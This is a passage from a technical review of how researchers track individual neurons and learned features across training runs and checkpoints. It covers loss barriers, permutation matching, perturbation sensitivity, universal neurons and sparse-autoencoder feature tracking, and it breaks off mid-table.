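Relabeling neurons can create a high barrier by itself. In the two-neuron layer from the start of the report, the original and swapped versions both output −8 at (2, 1) and 12 at (1, 2). Averaging their weights gives both neurons incoming weights (4.5, −2), bias 0 and outgoing weight 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 everywhere. Undoing the swap removes the barrier. Researchers therefore usually measure the barrier again after using a matching algorithm to reorder one network's neurons to resemble the other's.

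Rescaling also creates a barrier that reordering can't remove. Halfway between the original layer and the version with A rescaled by 4, neuron A contributes 15.6 at (2, 1) instead of 10. So two networks can compute the same function even if a barrier remains after reordering.

### A one-bit change

Researchers noticed unexplained variation between runs before anyone measured barriers between such copies. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice. The only difference between the runs was that they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount float32 allows. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

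After one epoch, the two networks had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56%. After three, they had 41.27% and 30.85%. Both finished at about 90%, so the final accuracies alone give little sign that the runs had diverged.

Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness. Networks with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, while networks that differed only through rounding noise in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations, disagreed on 10.5%. In one test, this noise changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. The same seed, code and data therefore don't guarantee the same network unless every operation is deterministic.

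In one-layer models, however, a one-bit change left the weights close to those of the unchanged run throughout training, so the amplification depends on having more than one layer.

### The butterfly effect

In most experiments of this kind, noise enters throughout training, so it's hard to tell when the runs separate. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a single change. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it and perturbed one copy. Then they trained both copies to the end with the same batches and data augmentation, using deterministic arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the copies stayed identical.

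Their main network was ResNet-20, a small relative of ResNet-18. They trained it for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it reached about 89% accuracy. They perturbed the weights in two ways. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of one randomly chosen batch, like a single extra training step, and a Gaussian perturbation adds random noise. They set the size of both perturbations relative to the network's random starting weights.

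A batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier by the end. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of this relative size to fewer and fewer weights, and the barrier still appeared when only one weight in about a million differed. Gaussian perturbations generally had less effect, but they also led to high barriers when applied at the start of training. Kwok and colleagues plot the barrier heights but don't list them, so the contrast between conditions is clearer than the exact values.

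The same perturbations had much less effect when applied only 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% produced any barrier. A falling learning rate can't explain the early gain in stability, because the learning rate was still rising during the first 2% of training.

Sign flips may be an early step in the divergence, since switching a neuron on or off changes its gradient, but Kwok and colleagues didn't test this. In a simple chaotic system, the distance between the copies would grow exponentially, but in their experiments neither the distance nor the barrier grew that way.

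They also found that a warm-up ten times as long and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even the two together didn't remove the barriers caused by perturbations at the start of training. Networks trained with AdamW were less stable than those trained with plain gradient descent and momentum. Their main text and appendix contradict each other on whether larger batches and weight decay improve stability.

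The contrast between early and late perturbations seems to conflict with an earlier result. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before adding noise, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as with noise from the start. But their noise continued for the remaining 450 epochs, while Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights once. Summers and Dinneen also measured variation in accuracy, which can occur without a barrier between two networks because networks in the same basin can still classify individual images differently.

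### Had the neurons only changed places?

Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons with an algorithm that matches them by their weights, but the barriers stayed as high as before. Reordering should have lowered the barriers if the perturbation had only caused the same features to end up at different indices. The copies' internal activations also differed more when the barrier was higher, according to a measure that ignores the order of neurons. These results suggest that the networks had learned different functions.

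The algorithm may have missed a better permutation, which weakens the evidence from matching. Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the same kind of matching often lowers barriers between networks with different starting weights. However, matching tends to work best in wide networks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues used a ResNet-20 twice as wide because narrower versions were known to keep much larger barriers after matching. Repeating the perturbation experiment at that width would be useful.

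In the ResNets, matching also moved somewhat more neurons to new indices when the barrier was higher. But reassigning those neurons didn't improve the mixture, so they may not have traded roles. The algorithm pairs every neuron, even those with no good counterpart.

### Fine-tuned copies

Pretrained image networks were much more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps and perturbed one of them. The table gives the final distance between the copies' weights when they started from a late pretraining checkpoint. The barrier was 0.00 in every case.

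| Relative size of the perturbation | Distance if perturbed at the first step | Distance if perturbed 10% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| 0.001 | 39.5 | 38.0 |
| 0.01 | 40.4 | 38.2 |

Making the perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance by less than 3%. Almost all of the distance therefore came from later training, which amplified even the smallest perturbation. The copies drifted apart but stayed in the same basin. In the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the distances were about 60 to 71 and the barriers were at most 0.01.

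More pretraining didn't always lower the barriers between copies. Kwok and colleagues compared checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the highest barriers. One of these was QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. On that task, the last checkpoint also led to the best accuracy, at 91% compared with 89% and 84% for the earlier two. High barriers between copies therefore don't mean that either copy has learned the task badly.

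They found a similar pattern in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, when they fine-tuned it on school-level maths problems. Later checkpoints from its three-trillion-token pretraining run produced higher barriers. In both language models, early or large perturbations had a larger effect than late or small ones. These results are averages of only two runs per setting.

In BERT and the vision transformers tested, weight matching left every neuron at its original index, even when there was a barrier between the copies. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuned models inherit their indices. But the neuron at that index may still have changed. The result shows only that the algorithm found no better match by weights, and it may have got stuck at the original order because it starts there and improves one layer at a time.

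### One permutation for two whole runs

A neuron permutation that aligns two runs from different seeds at the end of training can also fit their earlier checkpoints. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) trained two copies of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in its main experiment, with different starting weights and batch orders. It matched the final networks' neurons, then applied the resulting permutation to every saved checkpoint of one run.

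Without reordering, the trained networks had an error barrier of about 70 percentage points, enough to bring a ten-class classifier most of the way to random guessing. With the final permutation, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. The earliest checkpoints are weak evidence compared with the later ones, because an untrained network already gets about 90% of the images wrong, so its error can't rise by more than about 10 points.

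Suppose the final permutation pairs neuron 17 in one run with neuron 203 in the other. If neurons often swapped features during training, this pairing should fail at earlier checkpoints, unless both runs made the same swaps at the same time. The final permutation also works at earlier checkpoints, which suggests that many of the features that matter to the loss stay at the same indices for most of a run.

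The researchers also tested runs that share a checkpoint. They trained a parent network to a chosen epoch, then started two "children" from its weights with different batch orders. Children that separated before about epoch 5 usually ended with a barrier between them, while those that separated later stayed linearly connected for the rest of training.

Sharma and colleagues also compared children of parents trained from different seeds. They computed a permutation that aligned the final networks of two parent runs, A and B. From about epoch 5 onwards, the same permutation also aligned a child of A with a child of B, although the matching algorithm had never used either child. A correspondence between neurons can thus survive a change in batch order once the early, unstable phase is over. They trained these networks with a short warm-up and no weight decay, and when stability begins varies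 with the network and dataset.

These results are in some tension with the failed matching in *The Butterfly Effect*. If permutations can connect networks with entirely different starting weights, they should also be able to connect two copies that began almost identically. Network width or the choice of matching algorithm may explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues found that matching by weights failed on checkpoints before about epoch 80, even though the permutation found at the end of training worked on them. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that no working permutation exists.

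Their result also covers only pairs of runs. When they aligned networks A and B separately to a third network C, the barrier between A and B fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed well above the barrier they got by matching A and B directly. Labeling neurons consistently across many runs is harder than matching them between two.

### What a barrier can't say about neuron 17

The loss barrier between two copies is a single number for the whole network, so even a barrier of zero doesn't prove that neuron 17 has the same role in both.

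Suppose a layer receives two brightness values, x₁ and x₂, which are never negative. In one copy, neuron 17 computes ReLU(x₁) and neuron 18 computes ReLU(x₂). In the other copy, they have swapped roles. Both neurons have an outgoing weight of 1, so both copies output x₁ + x₂. Along the straight line between them, the output is

$$\big[(1-\alpha)x_1 + \alpha x_2\big] + \big[\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2\big] = x_1 + x_2$$

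Neuron 17 depends on a different input variable in each copy, yet every mixture of the two copies gives the correct answer, so the barrier is zero. This is because both neurons stay active on every input and have equal outgoing weights. Neither condition holds in the earlier example with A and B, where the same kind of swap produces a high barrier.

Real networks also allow more than one low-barrier pairing. Sharma and colleagues compared the permutation from matching A and B directly with the one from matching both to C. The two permutations agreed on few neurons, and no more often in wider networks, even though the barrier from the indirect route fell with width. Using the barrier to decide which neuron in B corresponds to neuron 17 in A could therefore give two different answers.

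One neuron can also change without raising the barrier much, because the loss is averaged over the whole dataset. If neuron 17 fires on one text in 100,000, its effect on the average loss may be smaller than the measurement noise. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with a barrier of zero had different internal activations.

Conversely, a high barrier shows that averaging the two sets of weights hurts performance, but it doesn't prove that neuron 17 changed. The cause could be in another layer, or in how later neurons use neuron 17's output. To find out whether neuron 17 changed, researchers have to compare its activations on the same inputs and its effect on the network's output in both copies.

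### Architectures that give features a fixed place

In ordinary layers, which neuron learns which feature depends on chance. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) studies architectures in which the same neurons learn the same features across independent seeds, and calls such neurons identifiable.

The architectures add a fixed part to each layer's weights:

$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D \odot W$$

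W holds the trainable weights, F holds constants shared by every run, and D holds a constant multiplier for each trainable weight. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting an entry of D to zero freezes the corresponding weight at its value in F.

If each neuron has different frozen weights, swapping two neurons generally changes the network's function, so the permutation symmetry is gone. But this may make little difference on real data. Suppose one neuron gets no input from a certain pixel because its weight for that pixel is frozen at zero. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so they can supply most of the missing information, and two neurons with different frozen weights can still learn the same feature.

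Bürgin and colleagues therefore ask how large the trainable weights must be for a neuron to compute a given feature. In the simplest case, every entry of D is 1, and a neuron with fixed weights f needs a trainable part a − f to reach total weights a. The squared size of that part is its cost, which weight decay tries to keep low. If two neurons with fixed weights f₁ and f₂ learn total weights a₁ and a₂, exchanging their features changes the total cost by

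$$\Delta = 2\,(a_1 - a_2)\cdot(f_1 - f_2)$$

For example, let the fixed weights be (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the learned weights (3, 1) and (1, 3). The total loss is 2, but it would be 26 if the neurons exchanged features, so training would tend to put each feature on the same neuron in every run. If the two inputs were always equal, however, both sets of fixed weights would triple the input, and exchanging the features would no longer increase the loss. Identifiability therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

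Bürgin and colleagues prove that, with random fixed weights of scale σ, the smallest gap between any two neurons' fixed parts, as seen by the data, is typically at least of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{k}\;m^{-2/k}$$

where m is the number of neurons and k is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For 64 neurons and σ = 1, leaving out a constant factor, this is 0.02 for k = 2 but 4.4 for k = 32. With few directions, a wide layer can't avoid having some neurons with nearly the same fixed part.

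In experiments with pairs of 64-neuron networks trained on artificial data, averaging each pair's weights without reordering any neurons reduced accuracy. The drop shrank as k increased, from 46.4 percentage points at k = 2 to 15.7 at k = 8 and 6.1 at k = 32. Each figure is an average over only two pairs.

Further experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. When the frozen weights were all zero, the barriers between fully connected networks stayed high, even though the architecture had no permutation symmetry left. Reordering the neurons lowered these barriers about as well as in ordinary networks. When the frozen weights had large random values, the fully connected networks were linearly connected without any reordering, and the ResNets were partly so. At every stage of training, matching these networks' neurons by index gave almost as much similarity as using the best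 permutation.

Freezing some weights at zero can work if the data varies along only a few of the raw inputs. In one experiment, the data consisted of two independent numbers, each copied into between one and ten input positions. With one copy of each number, the networks were linearly connected without reordering their neurons. With ten copies, the loss barrier between the networks was high, because a neuron whose weight on one copy was frozen at zero could still get the same number from another copy.

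If a network's fixed weights are much larger than its trainable part, the network stays close to one with random, untrained features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a network can't approximate some functions well. An architecture that makes neurons easier to identify across seeds may therefore learn less useful features.

The same argument may help explain why a neuron's index still identifies it after fine-tuning. Two fine-tuned copies share their pretrained weights, which play a role similar to F. To exchange features, two neurons would each have to move the full distance between their pretrained weights, and fine-tuning usually moves them much less. The analogy is closest for methods such as LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the pretrained weights themselves, so a long enough run could still move a neuron away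 from its original role.

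## Following one neuron through the checkpoints of a run

Within a single training run, a neuron's index is the right label to start with, because the optimiser never swaps neurons' positions. But the neuron at that index may change what it does.

### What breaks the index

A few operations break the link between index and history, usually without any error message.

Some training methods reset neurons that have stopped firing by giving them new random weights. The index then belongs to a new neuron, and the old neuron's history should end at the reset. If nobody logged the resets, comparing checkpoints can reveal them, because a reset neuron's weights suddenly become unrelated to their previous values while its neighbours' weights barely change.

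Pruning can change the indices of the neurons that remain. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prune neurons in transformers whose feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, only some of which process each token. To remove a neuron, they delete its rows in the gate and linear-branch matrices and its column in the outgoing matrix. Suppose this removes neurons 3 and 8 from an expert with ten neurons. Neuron 4 then becomes neuron 3, and neuron 10 becomes neuron 8. Because the method keeps a different number of neurons in each expert, the shift also differs between experts. A saved list of the surviving neurons' original indices is enough to recover the old numbering.

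When a layer is widened, existing neurons keep their indices if the new neurons go at the end, but inserting them anywhere else shifts the later indices. Some methods widen a layer by splitting a neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, so the original neuron has two equally good successors.

If each checkpoint's neurons are sorted separately before export, a neuron's index is only its rank, which can jump from one checkpoint to the next. It's safer to sort one checkpoint and apply the same order to all the others. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) does this in a map of all 147,456 feed-forward neurons of a code model, fixing the order within each layer once and then reusing it.

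### Two curves that cross

Suppose that between two checkpoints neuron A's mean activation rises from 0.50 to 0.54, while neuron B's falls from 0.53 to 0.51.

| Curve | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| Neuron B | 0.53 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Top-ranked neuron | 0.53 (B) | 0.54 (A) | +0.01 |
| Second-ranked neuron | 0.50 (A) | 0.51 (B) | +0.01 |

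The "top neuron" curve joins the start of B's history to the end of A's. Anyone who plotted activity by rank would conclude that both neurons had become slightly more active, although B had become less active. Their average rises by 0.01 either way, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

An extra checkpoint can make the top-ranked curve change direction even though neither neuron does. If both neurons change at a steady rate, they cross at 0.52, halfway between the original checkpoints. With a checkpoint there, the curve falls from 0.53 to 0.52 before rising to 0.54.

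Picking a neuron by rank and then following it by index avoids the splice but introduces a bias. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with normally distributed keys, the highest key is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the keys at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9 and the same spread, the neuron that is highest at one will average only 3.3 standard deviations above the mean at the other. This drop occurs whether the other checkpoint is earlier or later, so the neuron seems to peak at whichever checkpoint the researcher used to pick it. If the drop is due to measurement noise, choosing the neuron on one set of inputs and measuring it on another removes the bias.

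With the index as the label, a rank correlation becomes a useful measurement. Zhou and colleagues scored the importance of each neuron j by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\, h_{j,t})^2}\;\cdot\;\|d_j\|$$

Here h is the neuron's activation on token t, p is the weight the model gives the neuron's expert on that token, and d is the vector of the neuron's outgoing weights. Rescaling the linear branch doesn't affect this score. Zhou and colleagues then compared the importance rankings at different checkpoints using Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. The last column below converts each correlation to the share of neuron pairs whose order differs between the two checkpoints, assuming the scores are jointly normal.

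| Model | Checkpoints compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Adjacent | 0.94 | 11% |
| OLMoE | First and last | 0.34 | 39% |
| OpenMoE | Adjacent | 0.84 | 17% |
| OpenMoE | First and last | 0.45 | 35% |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs. The ranking looks fairly stable from one checkpoint to the next, but by the end of pretraining it has lost most of its resemblance to the ranking at the first checkpoint.

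A neuron's importance could also change because the model sends different tokens to its expert. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the neuron ranking changed substantially while at most 5% of the routing shifted. They found 240 in OLMoE, and 209 met both conditions again on different text. So neither routing nor the choice of text explains most of these changes.

The rankings moved much less after pretraining. The median correlation between successive released versions was above 0.99. The main exception was supervised fine-tuning, the first round of training on example answers, where the median was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for a third model, Instella.

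### Testing whether a neuron has changed

We can't tell from a change in a neuron's importance whether it now responds to different inputs. Three comparisons can help determine this, and they fail in different situations.

The cheapest is the cosine similarity between the neuron's weights at two checkpoints:

$$\cos(w, w') = \frac{w \cdot w'}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|}$$

The cosine between two weight vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their scale, and 0 in the earlier example, where neuron A's weights turned from (3, 4) to (4, −3). Two random vectors of 4,096 weights typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though it means the weights have turned by 73 degrees. A gated neuron needs separate cosines for its gate, its linear branch and its outgoing weights, since one of these can turn while the others don't.

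Comparing weights alone can miss a change that comes from earlier layers. The second comparison is therefore the correlation between the neuron's activations in the two checkpoints on the same text. But frequent inputs dominate a correlation. Suppose a neuron fires with strength 1 on French text, which makes up 1% of tokens, and also on chemical formulas, which make up 0.01%. If it stops responding to formulas, the correlation is still 0.995. A researcher who cares about the formulas has to test them separately.

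The third comparison, a self-match test, correlates neuron 17 at one checkpoint with every neuron in the same layer at the next, then checks whether the best match is still neuron 17.

| Correlation with itself | Correlation with the best other neuron | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The neuron still responds to the same inputs |
| Low | Low | Its behaviour changed, or a method reset it |
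| Low | High | Someone reordered the file, or another neuron took over the role |
| High | High | The layer contains a near-duplicate |

Reordering the neurons in a checkpoint file moves whole weight vectors to new indices at once, usually for many neurons. When one neuron takes over another's role during training, the weights at each index change gradually and stay nearly the same from one checkpoint to the next.

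When neurons are near-duplicates, which one matches best means little. If neuron 17 correlates at 0.970 with neuron 17 at the later checkpoint and at 0.975 with neuron 40, it fails the test, but the gap of 0.005 could easily be noise. Reporting both correlations is more informative than reporting pass or fail.

A neuron can pass every self-match test between neighbouring checkpoints and still end up doing something else. In the earlier half turn of neurons P and Q, each neuron's weights have a cosine of 0.9998 with their values one degree earlier, but by the end their cosine with the starting weights is −1. P's best match among the starting neurons is then Q. It's therefore worth testing each neuron against a fixed reference checkpoint as well as the previous one.

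The choice of reference checkpoint matters too. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) found that the activations of the language model OLMo-2 were very similar at checkpoints within one phase of training but changed substantially between phases. If the reference comes from an earlier phase, most neurons in the layer may fail to match it, so a failed match is little evidence about any one neuron.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

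Some neurons have close counterparts in independently trained models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds and found that 1–5% of neurons are "universal", meaning that they consistently fire on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied how universal neurons develop. They used five GPT-2 Small models, each saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, and recorded activations on 5 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They then subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing the other model's neuron activations within each layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5.

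About 4.7% of neurons were universal at the first checkpoint, 5.6% at the second and 5.7% at the third. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This is strong persistence, since only about 6% would have stayed universal if universality at the two checkpoints were unrelated. The share that stayed universal was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle layers.

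But "persistence" here means that the neuron at the same index is universal again, so a neuron that switched from one common role to another would count as persistent. Such switches are probably rare. Nandan and colleagues don't report how well each neuron correlates with its own earlier activations, but the activations they recorded would be enough to check.

Their figure also can't be extended to ordinary neurons. It covers only about one neuron in twenty, selected because different runs tend to learn them, and these may well be the most stable. Even this group changes between checkpoints. If exactly 80% persisted from the first checkpoint to the second, about a third of the universal neurons at the second would be new. Some neurons presumably enter or leave the group by barely crossing the threshold, for example by moving from 0.49 to 0.51.

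### Neurons that carry Python grammar

Neurons look less stable in a much more detailed record. Wilam (2026), in the single-author preprint *Representational drift in a code model*, followed neurons by index through 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, covering training from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`, Wilam measured how much more strongly every neuron responded to the token in its grammatical role than to the same token elsewhere, for example in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference, 7,373 neurons, are the construct's "carriers".

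To measure how much of any change was noise, Wilam built every set of prompts twice to the same design. At a single trained checkpoint, the two versions agreed on about 84% of the carriers. Two checkpoints would therefore differ by about 16% even if nothing had changed, so Wilam subtracted that amount from the measured difference.

Early in the record, 54% of carriers dropped out within 1,000 steps, beyond this noise. After 84 billion tokens, the figure was 19%. Turnover kept slowing, but none of the 169 sets settled. Late in training, about 30% of carriers still dropped out over 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

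The model's behaviour settled much sooner. For 16 constructs, the grammar constrains the next token, so Wilam could measure how well the model had learned these rules. The loss at those positions had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised this loss by 0.40 nats (a unit of prediction error) more than removing random neurons did. For the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens, the difference was 0.14 nats, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The early list of important neurons had gone out of date, although the behaviour it was meant to explain had hardly changed.

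Little of the turnover in the top 5% happened merely because other neurons overtook the ones that dropped out. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's own score fell by more than the noise. The full list of scores, compared without a cutoff, also kept changing, though more slowly over time. Each score is relative to how much the neuron normally varies, so a change in the neuron's response to other code can also affect it. Even so, the turnover is mostly a change in what neurons do and only partly a change of labels.

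Wilam also measured how far the weights of one layer moved, which bears on the earlier question of whether updates to a large model add up or cancel. If every update moved each weight by the learning rate η in an independent direction, D updates would move it by about η√D. If the updates all pointed the same way, they would move it much further. Over 20,000 to 30,000 updates, the actual movement was 65% of η√D early in training and 30% late in training. Independent updates are therefore the better approximation for this model, although the updates partly cancel late in training. The η√D estimate assumes an optimiser like Adam, because the developers didn't publish which one they used.

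These results come from artificial prompts and one training run of one model, with a constant learning rate. Carriers changed more slowly on a branch of the run where the learning rate fell, but the training data changed at the same time, so the cause is unclear.

Other evidence suggests that stability depends on the architecture and on which neurons one counts. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) compares OLMo-7B, an ordinary dense transformer, with the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. In OLMoE, the roughly 1% of neurons that contributed most to learning facts stayed the same throughout training. In OLMo-7B, the top 1% at checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart overlapped by at most 10.2%, according to Wilam's summary, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The OLMoE result does not necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.34 that Zhou and colleagues found in the same model family,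 because the two measure importance differently and a stable top 1% is compatible with heavy reordering among the other 99%.

### Can near-duplicates exchange roles?

If two neurons respond to nearly the same inputs, much of one neuron's contribution to the output can shift to the other with little effect on the loss. Suppose two ReLU neurons have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1.8 and 0.2. Only the sum of the outgoing weights matters, so changing them to 0.2 and 1.8 leaves the network's function unchanged. Removing neuron 1 would eliminate 90% of the pair's contribution before the exchange, but only 10% after it. Activation correlations can't reveal the exchange because neither neuron's activations change. Comparing outgoing weights or removing one neuron at a time can.

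Training doesn't automatically produce such an exchange. The two neurons have the same activation, so their outgoing weights receive the same gradient, and a plain gradient step preserves the difference of 1.6. Weight decay shrinks that difference towards zero. It would pull both weights towards 1 and leave them there, so the neurons would share the role equally instead of one taking it over from the other.

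The gradients of the incoming weights, however, are proportional to each neuron's outgoing weight, so neuron 1's are nine times as large as neuron 2's. After one step, the neurons are generally no longer exact duplicates, and their outgoing gradients differ too. Noise from the choice of batches can then shift the balance toward either neuron, which makes a complete exchange possible.

A direct test would start with pairs of neurons whose activations correlate above, say, 0.9. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the effect of removing each neuron alone and both together. In an exchange, one neuron's effect falls while the other's rises, and the effect of removing both stays roughly constant. Repeating the measurements on unrelated pairs of similar importance would show how often this pattern arises by chance.

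None of the studies in this section ran that test, but some of their results fit the idea. In Wilam's data, 57% of neurons that left a set of carriers later came back, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The typical absence lasted 10,000 steps. This suggests a lasting pool of neurons that can do the job, with different members doing it at different times. Near-duplicates alternating in a role would produce such returns. However, Wilam didn't check whether the neurons that replaced one another were similar, and neurons entered and left together only about 1.5 times as often as they would if they were independent.

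The evidence for a handover between attention heads is clearer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces how the language model Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Over training, the mechanism moved gradually from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13, and the most important neurons changed along with it. Wilam notes that accuracy on the task had settled by step 2,000, but the heads kept changing after that. So a role can move between parts of a model while the model's behaviour stays much the same. Because this role moved to a different layer, a self-match test restricted to one layer would find no successor.

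### Tracking feature directions instead

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often track learned directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. The SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, and an active feature adds its decoder direction to the sum.

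SAE features can be easier to interpret than neurons, but they don't keep a fixed index across checkpoints as neurons do. Two separately trained SAEs number their features independently, even when they are trained on neighbouring checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching the features afterwards is error-prone because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features. If a feature has no match, the model may have lost it, or the second SAE may just not have learned it.

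*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method that restores the continuity by starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE. Later SAEs then need less than a twentieth of the training steps, and feature 500 in one descends directly from feature 500 in the one before. Xu and colleagues applied the method to Pythia and GPT-2 models and examined the texts that most activated each feature. Some features kept responding to the same word throughout training. Others shifted to a new word or a broader concept, and some began as noise and gradually acquired a meaning.

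They also compared each feature's decoder direction with its final direction. Most directions moved a lot during training, and many kept moving after the feature's meaning had settled. A feature that consistently responds to one concept can therefore have a different direction at each checkpoint, so a direction saved from an early checkpoint may not work in a later one.

Starting from the previous SAE solves the numbering problem, but behaviour can again change while the number stays the same, which is the main weakness of a neuron's index. When feature 500 shifts from one word to another, it is also unclear whether the model changed or the SAE reassigned that entry during its own training. To justify the method, Xu and colleagues prove that activations change by less than a small amount ε per update if the learning rate is low enough. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart,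 so the proof only guarantees a change below 1,000ε between them.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a fresh SAE at each of seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. They paired features across checkpoints by the correlation of their activations, which had to be at least 0.5, and counted a feature without a partner as born or dead. This method avoids carrying over an old label, but failed matches look like births and deaths.

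About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. After 1,000 of 143,000 steps, their activation patterns were already close to the final ones, but their decoder directions were still nearly unrelated to the final ones. SAE-Track also reports that meaning settles before direction. Part of the contrast here comes from the method, because features could count as persistent only if their activations stayed correlated, and there was no such requirement for their directions.

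The late changes in direction still matter, because a feature's function, like a neuron's, depends on its output direction as well as on when it fires. In the smaller model, Stecher and colleagues replaced the decoder directions of the final SAE's persistent features with those from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed those features (0.90).

Another approach is to fit one dictionary, called a crosscoder, to all checkpoints at once, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does. For a given input, each feature has one activation shared by all checkpoints, but a separate decoder direction at each. To compare a feature's strength at two checkpoints, the paper divides the length of its second direction by the sum of both lengths. Lengths of 3 and 1 give 0.25, so the feature is stronger at the first checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* applies a related method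 to the vectors with which a model scores each possible next token, and adds a switch that lets a feature be active for different tokens at different checkpoints.

A crosscoder removes the need to match features between checkpoints, because feature 500 is the same dictionary entry in all of them. But this also means that a feature can't change what it responds to. If part of a model switches from responding to French text to responding to German text, the crosscoder has to represent this as a French feature that fades and a German one that grows, which doesn't show that the same neurons were involved in both.

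Shared dictionaries can also show differences that aren't real. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, lists two ways this happens. The penalty that limits how many features are active can shrink a shared feature more in one condition than in another, making it look specific to one. Training can also split one mechanism across several features. Across checkpoints, a feature that never changed could therefore look like one feature disappearing and another appearing. *ChronoLens* trains a control crosscoder with the same data and settings, and accepts the main crosscoder's results only if it finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as the control. Adding another checkpoint requires refitting the dictionary, and the new feature indices may not match the old ones.

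A frozen SAE avoids renumbering. *From Weights to Features* (2026) trains an SAE on a base model, keeps it fixed during fine-tuning and measures how much each feature's activation changes on a set of inputs. This works well as long as the model keeps using roughly the same directions. But a fixed dictionary has no entries for new features, and it can miss old features whose directions change. Suppose a feature activates when the activation vector extends more than 1.2 along the feature's direction, and French text produces a vector that extends 2. If fine-tuning turns the model's French direction by 60 degrees, the same text extends only 1 along the old direction, so the frozen feature no longer activates, although the model may represent French as strongly as before.

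*TopK Language Models* (2025) builds sparsity into the language model by keeping only the largest entries of a hidden state active, so no separate SAE dictionary is needed. Researchers can then follow one coordinate by its index through checkpoints and layers, as they would an ordinary neuron. This removes the doubt about whether the model or the SAE changed, but the model must be trained this way from the start.

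## Matching neurons by similarity instead of by rank

If two models don't store corresponding neurons at the same indices, researchers have to pair the neurons. Sorting pairs them by their rank on a single number. Matching compares every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Near-ties can still occur, but they are much rarer because two neurons that have similar values for one number usually differ in many other ways.

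### Three neurons, sorted and matched

Suppose a layer has neurons 1, 2 and 3, and a slightly changed copy has neurons a, b and c in an unknown order. The table gives their activations on four texts.

| Neuron | French | German | Code | Maths | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.00 |
| a | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
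| b | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
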